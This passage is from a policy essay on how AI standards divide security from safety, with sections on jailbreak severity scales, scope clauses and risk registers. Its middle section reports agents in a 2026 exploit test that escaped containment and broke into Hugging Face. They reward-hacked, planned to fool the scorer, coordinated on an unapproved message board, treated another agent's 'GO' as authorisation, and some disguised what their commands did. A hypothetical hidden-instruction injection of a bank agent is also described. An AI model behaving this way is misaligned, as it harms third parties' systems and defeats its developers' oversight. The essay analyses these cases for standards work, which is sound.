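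The argument for treating every bypass as a security failure is weakest in disregarding the output. The same technique might make one chatbot swear and another give instructions for a weapon, and no sensible team would treat these as equally urgent. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Ordinary security teams also judge a flaw by its consequences, so they treat a flaw in a payroll system as more serious than the same flaw in an online lunch menu.

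### Deciding the rule before testing it

The two positions are compatible if one group decides what a model should refuse and another tests whether the refusal holds. The programmes on biological risks already work roughly like this. Anthropic makes the judgement about content when it chooses the questions and grading rules, before testing begins. Deciding whether a researcher has succeeded is then mostly a technical matter.

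The same approach could work for phishing. A developer's policy staff could write 200 requests that the chatbot should refuse and another 200 that it should accept, including some from companies that test their own employees. The security team could then measure how many forbidden requests get through when someone deliberately rewords them, and how many legitimate ones the defences block. Such a list would be harder to write for hateful text, because people disagree more about particular examples and meaning depends more on context.

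The insult would still be outside security, since the customer asked an ordinary question and did not bypass any safeguards. The security team would have reason to investigate only if someone seemed to have planted the remark.

On this approach, prEN 18282's broad definition of direct prompt injection is defensible, but it needs a clearer reference point than "intended use". The draft could refer instead to the provider's documented restrictions. A jailbreak would then count as an attack if it defeated one of these restrictions, and an auditor could check the list. Asking for a birthday poem would not count unless the provider had forbidden it. However, this definition would recognise few jailbreaks if a provider had few restrictions, so a separate content safety standard would still have to address what the restrictions should be.

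### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on how serious a jailbreak is. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

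Zerlo's *Fable 5 Got Grounded*, a blog post that cites Reuters, reports that the government referred to national security, while Anthropic argued that the concern seemed to involve a narrow jailbreak. This second-hand account suggests that the two sides disagreed more about severity than about whether a jailbreak existed. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, and that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a rule that required withdrawing a model over any jailbreak would leave no models on the market.

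When Anthropic restored access, it also published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker and how broad that gain is. The phishing email would probably score low on capability gain, because a competent criminal could write one without help, but a method that unlocked many kinds of cyberattack would score higher.

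Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners worked on the draft, which is also meant to produce a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has opened another programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

The scale is useful because it gives jailbreaks something like the severity ratings that ordinary software flaws have. But the companies developing it also sell AI models or access to them, and a low score could help keep a product on the market. A scale from an independent standards body would be easier for a government to trust.

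## AI agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent, which operates other software on its own, can do harm that nobody wanted, whereas in a jailbreak a person wants the forbidden output. An agent may enter a computer without permission because someone tricked it, or because doing so was a way to finish its work. Definitions of security built around an outside attacker fit the case where someone tricked the agent, but they fit poorly when the agent was only trying to finish its work.

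### Two agents and one intrusion

Suppose the bank uses an agent to collect property valuations for mortgage applications. One afternoon the agent logs in to a valuation firm's computer, using a password that someone left on a public web page, and copies 500 records into the bank's files. The bank has no right to the records. This could have happened in two ways:

- **The hijacked agent.** A rival who wanted to get the bank into trouble hid instructions in a property document. They told any agent that read it to log in and copy the records.
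- **The agent pursuing its task.** Nobody hid anything. The bank asked for 500 valuations by six o'clock, the usual source was out of order, and the agent found the password while searching for another one.

The valuation firm's access records would look the same in both cases.

The rival is the kind of malicious third party that prEN 18282's definition of cybersecurity requires. In the second case, nobody tried to alter the agent's behaviour. The bank set the task without malice, and the agent can hardly be the third party because it is the system to be protected under that definition. The definition's wording is also older than most agents of this kind. A project proposal published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, takes it from a May 2022 draft of the European Commission's request for AI standards, written before the release of ChatGPT.

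The tests of lost confidentiality and unauthorised access give a different answer, because they can be applied to the valuation firm's computer instead of to the agent. ISO's definition of confidentiality includes unauthorised "processes", which would cover a running program, and its definition of an attack doesn't require a human attacker.

| Question | Hijacked agent | Agent pursuing its task |
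|---|---|---|
| Did a malicious third party act against the bank's agent? | Yes | No |
| Did the valuation firm lose confidentiality? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the access to the firm's computer unauthorised? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the agent's weakness specific to AI? | Yes | Yes |

The answer to the last question is "yes" in both cases because a program with hand-written rules would probably have ignored the hidden instructions, and it would have reported an error when its usual source failed.

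In both cases the valuation firm would have to change its password, but the bank would need different remedies. Filtering documents for hidden instructions might have stopped the hijacked agent but not the second one, which needed training or instructions to stop and report that it couldn't finish. Under the rule that Lin and colleagues propose, the second agent is a safety problem because the harm was unintended.

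### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 something close to the second case happened on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an isolated environment. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers:

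- **8 July:** Agents in the tests gained access to the public internet, which OpenAI had not meant them to have.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.
- **20 July:** OpenAI, investigating an alert from the day before, found evidence that its own agents were involved. It announced this the next day.

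OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the agents' messages and transcripts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

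### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, which the models expected Hugging Face to have. OpenAI's later post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names three further causes: persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Training had also rewarded some similar shortcuts.

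The figures support the point about impossible tasks. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the total (198 of 898) but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

METR gives a somewhat different motive for the attack. It says the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was secondary. The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours, without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any answer they hadn't found in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

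METR's account better explains why the agents carried on after they had the answers, and OpenAI's August post describes the same reasoning about the scorer. The evidence has limits, though. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report.

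Neither account suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts published in August make it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their tasks. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

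A test based on malice would therefore depend on reasoning traces that most victims never see. Even with those traces, it is unclear what malice would mean for a model that identifies a limit and crosses it to improve a score.

### A breach for one company and a failure of control for another

For Hugging Face, the intrusion by AI agents was an ordinary security breach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to internal data and credentials, and said it had removed the attacker's foothold. It had already gone to law enforcement, though it didn't yet know which model had powered the agents.

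The choice between "malicious" and "unauthorised" matters here. OpenAI's agents, or OpenAI itself, were clearly an unauthorised third party from Hugging Face's point of view, but probably not a malicious one. A definition that insisted on malice would exclude one of the best-documented intrusions of the year. (This is a test of the wording only, since prEN 18282 covers high-risk AI systems and Hugging Face's data-processing servers probably aren't one.)

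Content safety measures also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own machines.

The agents also entered OpenAI's own research systems, a breach much like Hugging Face's. But OpenAI had developed the models and failed to contain them, and they had behaved in ways it didn't want. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

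A standard about attacks on AI systems may not cover the harm that a developer's own agents do to others. ISO/IEC 27090, for instance, covers only threats to AI systems, and in this case nobody had poisoned, stolen or otherwise targeted the models. A developer could protect its models perfectly against outsiders and still release an agent that breaks into other people's computers.

### Fixing the flaws and leaving the behaviour

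OpenAI's earlier response shows what can happen when a company deals with only one side of such a problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the known routes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

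The responders found the flaws and fixed them, as security teams normally do. But the models still tended to look for new flaws whenever a task was too hard. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident didn't yet know about the message board or understand why agents were communicating. Someone who studied model behaviour might have recognised the pattern, although that is easier to say afterwards.

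Changing the behaviour isn't enough by itself either. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise systems in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that its customers use. This is OpenAI's own result, and Greenblatt notes that the independent investigation didn't cover safeguards. Even if the result holds, a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would leave seven, and one could be enough to break in and share what it found, so containment is still needed.

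### When one agent instructs another

Some of the July agents fall between the bank's two cases. One paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

This resembles indirect prompt injection because an agent read text from a source with no authority over it and acted against its developer's wishes. But the text came from another of OpenAI's agents, so there was again no malicious third party. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help whether the instructions come from a rival, a criminal or another agent.

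### What security documents already offer

The most useful existing rules limit what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. When an AI system interacts with other systems, provision 5.1.2-6 of the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to assess the risk of the permissions they give it and to grant only those it needs, which is the principle of least privilege. If the bank's agent had been able to reach only three approved valuation services, it could not have reached the valuation firm's computer, whether it was following the hidden instructions or trying to meet the deadline.

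But the provision covers only permissions that somebody grants. Nobody had given the bank's agent access to the valuation firm, and OpenAI's agents gained access by exploiting flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI still calls least privilege vital, but warns companies never to assume that any single control is fully robust.

Other ETSI provisions would help. Developers must use technical controls to separate the environments in which they build and tune models (5.2.2-3). Operators must log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1), but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs or monitor a system's internal states. An operator could therefore conform without reading its logs. Agents may also try to falsify the record. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made a command appear to do something it hadn't, though only in small tests. OpenAI says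 that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

ETSI's standard excludes academic research, so it might not apply to a model like the one that led the attack. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't cover OpenAI, which isn't an academic institution. ETSI presumably made the exclusion because it assumed that systems nobody deploys do little harm, and the July intrusion is strong evidence against that assumption.

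CoSAI's workstream "Secure Design Patterns for Agentic Systems" aims to update threat models for the use of AI, develop general designs for secure agents, and work out what agents mean for the infrastructure around them. Its description doesn't specify whether a threat has to come from outside the agent. CoSAI's charter doesn't settle this either, because its lists of inclusions and exclusions both omit agents that break into systems while pursuing their tasks. Good designs would probably restrain an agent whether or not the threat came from outside it.

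NIST has gone furthest in recognising the second kind. On 8 January, six months before the intrusion, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers three types of risk: hostile data, such as hidden instructions; insecure models, such as poisoned ones; and models that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. The bank's hijacked agent falls under the first type and its other agent under the third.

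Researchers at Princeton University replied that an agent can threaten security without being misaligned, because it may act differently each time it receives the same task. The bank's agent might report the missing source on 99 afternoons and use the password on the hundredth. The request is only for views and creates no requirements.

### Scope clauses since July

No standards body appears to have announced a change of scope in response to the intrusion. This is partly because the German comment period on CEN-CENELEC's draft closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, and SC 27 had settled the scope of ISO/IEC 27090 in 2025. NIST may issue guidance on malfunctions and unintended actions that would suit such incidents well, but it would follow from a workshop held in May, before the disclosure.

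The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for heads of security, came out on 27 July and treats the intrusion as an AI attack that no human directed. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, including how training produced them, which a conventional breach investigation would rarely do. In late August, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reported its experts' view that OpenAI's report did not settle which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

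A small change to the definitions would close most of the gap. A standard could treat any access that the affected system's owner hasn't authorised as a security matter, whether a person or software gained it. It could also require developers to prevent their agents from gaining such access to others' systems. The standard would then cover both of the bank's agents and OpenAI's, but not an agent that only quoted a customer the wrong interest rate.

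The rule would be harder to apply inside the bank. If an agent with permission to manage files deleted the mortgage archive to free up space, its access would be authorised, but the deletion might not be. That would depend on the bank's own rules, as with the broker's fifty applications.

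## The case for separate workstreams, and the case against

When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, one group of people has to close the hole and another has to change how the agent behaves. Standards bodies usually put such groups in different workstreams. Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for this, but five premises together make a reasonable one:

- Attackers adapt and accidents don't, so security needs its own methods and skills.
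- Countries can agree on security more easily than on fairness or acceptable content.
- A group with a narrow scope finishes sooner.
- A written scope limits what a group can approve, so its members know what they are committing themselves to.
- Dividing the work prevents two groups from doing the same job.

The premises about international agreement and speed are reconstructions of what supporters would probably say. The other premises have some basis in published documents, though some of those documents do not favour separation.

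### Attackers adapt and accidents do not

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in detail how the two fields' methods differ, although they want risk managers to bring the fields together. In their account, safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. They count biased and toxic output as safety problems, so their "safety" covers much of what security standards leave out.

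People who study accidents can often estimate from past data how common each fault is, because the rates stay fairly stable. Attackers change their methods, so past data are a poor guide to what they will do next. The two fields therefore tend to solve different mathematical problems. If L(m, x) is the loss when model m receives input x:

- To limit accidents, a developer chooses m to minimise the average of L(m, x) over ordinary inputs.
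- To limit attacks, a developer chooses m to minimise the maximum of L(m, x) over the inputs that an attacker could submit.

These can favour different models. Suppose the bank tests two credit models on 10,000 sound borrowers and on 50 fraudsters, each of whom keeps rewording an application to find the version most likely to succeed:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound borrowers refused, out of 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
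| Fraudsters who get a loan, out of 50 | 45 | 10 |

Someone who thought only about accidents would choose Model 1, and someone who thought only about attacks would choose Model 2. If the bank loses €400 on each sound borrower it refuses, Model 2 costs it another €80,000 but prevents 35 frauds, so it would save money if the average fraud cost more than about €2,300. Somebody has to make that comparison, and neither specialist has all the information it requires. The comparison also leaves out the effect on the extra 200 people whom Model 2 refuses.

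The fields also judge success differently. Security researchers often write off a defence once a single attack gets past it, but a safety measure that prevents most accidents is still worth having. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. A watermark can help ordinary readers even if a determined forger can remove it, so a security reviewer might reject one that a safety reviewer would rightly keep. Legislators sometimes confuse the two purposes and expect watermarks to stop forgers as well.

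This is a good argument for having specialists, but it supports a different boundary from the one in most scope clauses. People who write jailbreaks adapt just as people who steal models do, yet CoSAI puts the content that jailbreaks produce out of scope. Qi and colleagues point out that training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests works against people who ask plainly, but stopping people who reword their requests also takes security methods.

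AI agents adapt too. When OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used to reach the internet, the agents found another within a day of the tests resuming, with no attacker involved. The premise best supports separating security from fairness, because old loan decisions don't change in response to the bank's remedies.

American research funding offers an example of a strict division. Qi and colleagues report that the National Science Foundation (NSF) programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded defences against such adversaries through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Both subjects therefore received funding, but a researcher who wanted to study the choice between Model 1 and Model 2 might have found half the project out of scope at the NSF.

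Combining the fields under one name creates a risk that one of them will be forgotten. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to the security of AI. Word counts are crude evidence, but these fit their complaint that developers' reports seldom discuss attacks systematically. Their paper therefore supports naming security as a separate objective, although they oppose managing it in isolation.

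### Agreement between countries

Supporters of the second premise could point to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the US and the UK declined to sign a declaration that emphasised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. The British government complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. By contrast, hardly any government objects to stopping a competitor from copying a bank's model, and the two countries' cybersecurity agencies had already written joint guidelines on secure AI development, which ETSI later used for its European standard.

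But technical standards differ from political declarations. National bodies did agree on an international specification about unwanted bias, and JTC 21 adopted it for Europe with the same scope. Countries can agree on how to measure and reduce a gap between groups without agreeing on how large a gap is acceptable. Security standards rely on the same kind of compromise, since they usually let each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

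Security is also less neutral than the premise implies. Security measures protect the system owner's policy, whatever that policy is. Suppose a government ordered chatbots to refuse all criticism of its leaders. A user who got round the restriction would make the chatbot behave "contrary to its intended use", which is how JTC 21 describes a prompt injection. An engineer could strengthen the restriction without considering whether it was a good one.

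The history of nuclear cooperation partly contradicts the premise. Qi and colleagues report that the US often found it more feasible to share nuclear safety technology than nuclear security techniques, because details of its security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, two countries might agree that AI models should resist poisoning but refuse to tell each other how they protect their own. This is a smaller problem for published standards, which mostly describe measures in general terms, than for joint testing or exchanging incident reports.

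Translation adds a further difficulty because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for safety and security. Negotiators could sign an agreement on AI "security" with different lists of topics in mind. Even in English, the word's scope varies. Britain's AI Security Institute works on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which presumably counts as content safety under CoSAI's charter. People widely agree that such images are abhorrent, so disagreement over values can't be the reason for leaving all harmful content to others.

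### Whether a narrow scope is faster

ISO/IEC 27090, SC 27's guidance on threats to AI, is a good test of the third premise because its scope is so narrow. The project started in 2022, according to ISO27001security's 2026 blog post *AI security standard 27090*. ISO and IEC published the guidance about four years later, in October 2026.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is broader, with provisions on human oversight, explainable outputs and information for users about their data. The British government consulted on the code it is based on in 2024, and ETSI adopted the European standard in December 2025. The process took less than two years, about half as long as for the narrower document.

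The comparison is a little unfair to SC 27 because the count for ETSI leaves out the work the British did drafting their code before the consultation began. ETSI also started with a nearly complete text and needed agreement in Europe rather than worldwide. The consultant who runs ISO27001security blames ISO's slowness on the effort of aligning everyone involved, which has little to do with how many topics a document covers.

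European standards for the AI Act don't support the premise either. The only one the Commission has cited so far covers a provider's whole quality management system, while the narrower cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is still unpublished. But that may be because a management standard is easier to write than one on new kinds of attack.

In the cases available, the starting text and the number of parties who had to agree seem to have affected how long the work took more than the breadth of the scope did. These cases don't show that a broader ISO/IEC 27090 would have been quicker, and it might have taken six years. The only proper test would be to give the same committee the same subject with two different scopes, which is unlikely to happen.

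When a standard is narrow and slow to write, the topics it leaves out have to wait for another one. ISO27001security observes that SC 27 began its project in the year ChatGPT appeared, and complains that accidents, insiders and harm to anyone other than the system's owner are "underrepresented" in the result. It concedes that a document that takes three years or more can hardly keep up with risks that change daily. The criticism would be weaker if SC 27 had produced its narrow guidance in one year and a companion document in the next.

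### Scope, approval and patents

The rules that govern CoSAI firmly support the fourth premise. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), a project's scope of work "serves as a limit" on the standards-track documents it may approve. Once OASIS has set up a project, the project's governing board can amend the scope only by a special majority, and only to narrow it or remove an ambiguity.

CoSAI's board could therefore clarify what "scaled abuse prevention" means, but it couldn't add hallucinations to the scope, so the exclusions are firmer than the charter's phrase "does not envision" suggests. Sponsors who wanted guidance on hallucinations might still be able to publish an informal paper, because the limit on approval applies only to standards-track documents. But they couldn't add the paper to the charter's list of deliverables or have the project approve it as a specification.

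Patent commitments depend on scope as well. Suppose a company with a seat on the governing board owns two patents, one on a method of detecting poisoned data and one on a filter for hateful text:

1. The board approves a specification for detecting poisoned data, and nobody can follow it without using the company's patented method.
2. The company has promised not to enforce that patent against people who follow the specification, even if it contributed nothing to the text.
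3. The promise covers only specifications within the charter's scope at the time of approval. Content safety is out of scope, so the company's patent on the filter is unaffected.
4. If the company leaves the board, it remains bound in respect of drafts that the board approved more than seven days before it left.

The promise applies when a project uses certain open licences, including both licences named in CoSAI's charter. Contributors also make a separate promise about the text or code they contribute, and OASIS's wording of that promise does not mention the charter's scope.

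OASIS doesn't explain why a board can't widen a scope, but patents are a likely reason. If a board could, a company might join to work on data poisoning and then see the other members vote to add content filters, which would bring the company's patent on them into scope. Companies would probably be slower to join, or would involve more lawyers.

However, this only justifies having a fixed scope, and doesn't help decide what the scope should include. A project founded to cover both security and content safety would have given its members the same certainty. If a scope proves too narrow, the rules also let sponsors who can pay the minimum dues and name at least one contributor propose a new project. CoSAI's members could start one on content safety without changing CoSAI. ISO and ETSI have their own procedures, so the patent argument doesn't necessarily apply to them.

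### Duplicated work and problems without an owner

CoSAI says in its charter that it will work with groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts". This is a reason to talk to other groups rather than to exclude topics. Under the charter, each working group arranges its own collaborations, topic by topic. CoSAI's founders also complained in the charter that existing guidance on AI security was "often inconsistent and siloed", so they were aware of the risks of working separately.

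A better argument for dividing the work is that it shows who is responsible. *For Policy's Sake*, an online post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, argues that regulators who lump safety and security together put duties in the wrong place. For example, they may treat test attacks on a model purely as a security exercise when the purpose is to prevent harm to people. The lawyer finds the distinction useful for policy teams that must assign accountability.

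The same post shows how hard the sorting is. It lists Article 15 of the AI Act among the provisions relevant to safety, then says the article contains the core security obligations. The lawyer also acknowledges that rigid categories could strengthen the barriers between teams. The post is an informal request for comments, so it is better evidence of a practical need than of how well the distinction works.

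The main objection to separate workstreams is that two groups can each do their own job properly and still leave a problem that neither handles. For example, none of the main security documents clearly makes a chatbot's developer responsible for preventing a phishing email. Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that people can't be "flippant" about assigning one problem to bias and another to content, because things can get out of control quickly.

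The law can leave a similar gap. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American company could be liable if it provided no safeguards and its model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through the safeguards, its link to the harm might be too weak for liability. The clerk who fell for the phishing email might then have a claim only against the criminal, who might never be found. There is also little settled practice on how strong the safeguards should be.

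Defenders of separate workstreams can reply that people can fill a gap once they notice it, and that a single large committee might have missed the problem too. NIST's plans offer some support for the first point. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans a document of voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their intended tasks during training and evaluation, which closely matches the intrusion into Hugging Face. NIST also plans a task group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment.

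So someone may soon take responsibility for the problem, but only voluntarily, and only after agents had broken into another company. Participants in NIST's workshop also asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners, and NIST lists coordination between developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work. The existing division of labour therefore seems not to be clear enough to the people who have to use it.

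### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Some critics make the more serious charge that narrowing a body's scope drops a concern instead of handing it to someone else. Whether they are right depends partly on whether anyone has taken over the topic and has the means to deal with it.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

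Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the government had only corrected a misleading name. But Fortune (2025) points out that the institute had also explicitly addressed societal issues, such as AI's potential to manipulate public opinion. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original 2023 mandate, which included social harms.

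The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. He objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the agency's scope, and said it was unclear whether there was still a plan to address such harms.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle gave Parliament a partial answer in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said his department addressed bias and discrimination "in other places", and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance. In a letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, the UK government (2025) also justified the change by saying it would match what the public expected of such an institute.

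On paper, then, the government divided the work rather than dropping it, but the two parts may not be equal. The institute works directly with the companies that develop the most advanced models and tests what those models can do. Kyle didn't describe either of the other programmes as testing those models for bias. A team that develops remedies for bias in hospital software may do valuable work without getting access to a leading developer's unreleased model.

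The institute has kept its new name, but it uses "security" differently from standards bodies. Most of the risks on its list involve people using AI to cause harm, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems. Kyle's statement also mentions risks that come "from the models themselves", with no malicious person involved. The renaming therefore moved the institute away from fairness but not much closer to the subject of most AI security standards.

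### The renamed American institute

The American institute has changed its name at least twice. In February 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute. By January 2026 it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that month it issued draft guidance on testing language models, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

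The latest change probably has little to do with scope. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The defence department renamed its AI office to match and said existing programmes would continue as before.

Dropping the word "safety" from the centre's name looks more significant, because "standards" and "innovation" replaced it. However, the centre's requests and drafts suggest that its work has changed less than its name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still describes CAISSI as evaluating advanced models "for safety and capabilities", and the centre has also asked about agents that do harm with no attacker present, which many security standards leave out.

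### The revision of NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more relevant to the charge that concerns are being dropped, because it is where NIST deals with fairness. In an AI Action Plan published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST, the revision is to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) describes the plan's general purpose as removing regulatory barriers and promoting investment.

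The revision doesn't seem to be finished, since the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still describes version 1.0 as "being revised". When NIST published that version as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, it expected to hold a formal review with input from the AI community by 2028. An earlier revision was always possible, but the White House decided some of the changes in this one in advance.

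The instruction doesn't mention fairness or harmful bias by name, so NIST could keep that characteristic with different wording. If NIST interprets "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" narrowly and removes only the phrase, a bank could still use the framework to investigate why its model approves fewer applicants from group B. If NIST interprets it more broadly and removes the advice on differences between groups, the bank would need other guidance.

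Misinformation is a clearer case, since the instruction names it. CoSAI also excludes misinformation, but for a different reason. It is one coalition among many and can reasonably leave the topic to others. NIST's framework is the document such groups can rely on to cover it, and the notice about the revision doesn't name a replacement.

This exposes a weakness in the umbrella arrangement. NIST's Cyber AI Profile can focus on cybersecurity because another document covers the remaining characteristics. If NIST shortens that document, the Profile won't need to change, and a security team may not notice that anything is missing.

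Companies have some interest in preventing this. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions". They said that it gives everyone a "common language" and works across jurisdictions, and that companies had invested heavily in implementing it. As ABA Banking Journal describes it, their letter defended the structure but no particular characteristic, so NIST could satisfy them and still weaken the material on bias.

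NIST was still using the wider idea of trustworthiness in April 2026, nine months after the White House's instruction, when it released a concept note for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". This is a modest sign that the idea will survive in some form.

### Liaisons, shared registers and joint testing

Standards bodies can coordinate separate committees without merging them. The loosest way to do this is a liaison, such as the one between SC 27 and SC 42. There is little public evidence of how often a liaison changes a text. Experience with nuclear power suggests that coordination takes continuing effort. Qi and colleagues report that in 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency was still suggesting that the nuclear safety and security communities would benefit from more collaboration.

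Sharing leadership is a closer arrangement, but it doesn't guarantee coordination. Around April 2026, the US commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI, according to CNA's account of a report by The Information. The White House now reportedly plans to bring three of CAISSI's senior officials under those two, and one official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. This account is second-hand, and it is one-sided because it comes from the White House. The example also concerns policy on model testing, not standards.

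Within a single organisation, a shared risk register is often more practical. A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely it is, how much harm it would do and who is responsible. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how such registers can be combined into one picture of risk for the whole organisation. The draft brings together disciplines including cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and AI (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026).

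The bank's register might include these two entries, with fictional numbers:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost to the bank | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons the training file | 5% | €180,000, including an investigation | €9,000 |
| The model learns bias from old decisions | 40% | €80,000 in lost business | €32,000 |

A security team working alone would have listed only the first. With both on one register, the bank's managers can see that the bias is likely to cost more and deserves at least as much attention.

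But the register records only the bank's losses. NIST wants organisations to express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other business risks. If each of the 200 refused borrowers had to pay €500 more for a loan elsewhere, they would lose €100,000 in total, which the table does not include. The bank could add a column for harm to other people, much as the EU's draft on risk management requires providers to consider people's health, safety and rights.

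Witte also writes that cybersecurity governance should be "central to all risk management activities". This should ensure that security gets attention, but it could encourage a bank to put its security team in charge of the register, and that team may know little about discrimination. A manager responsible for the whole lending system would be a better choice.

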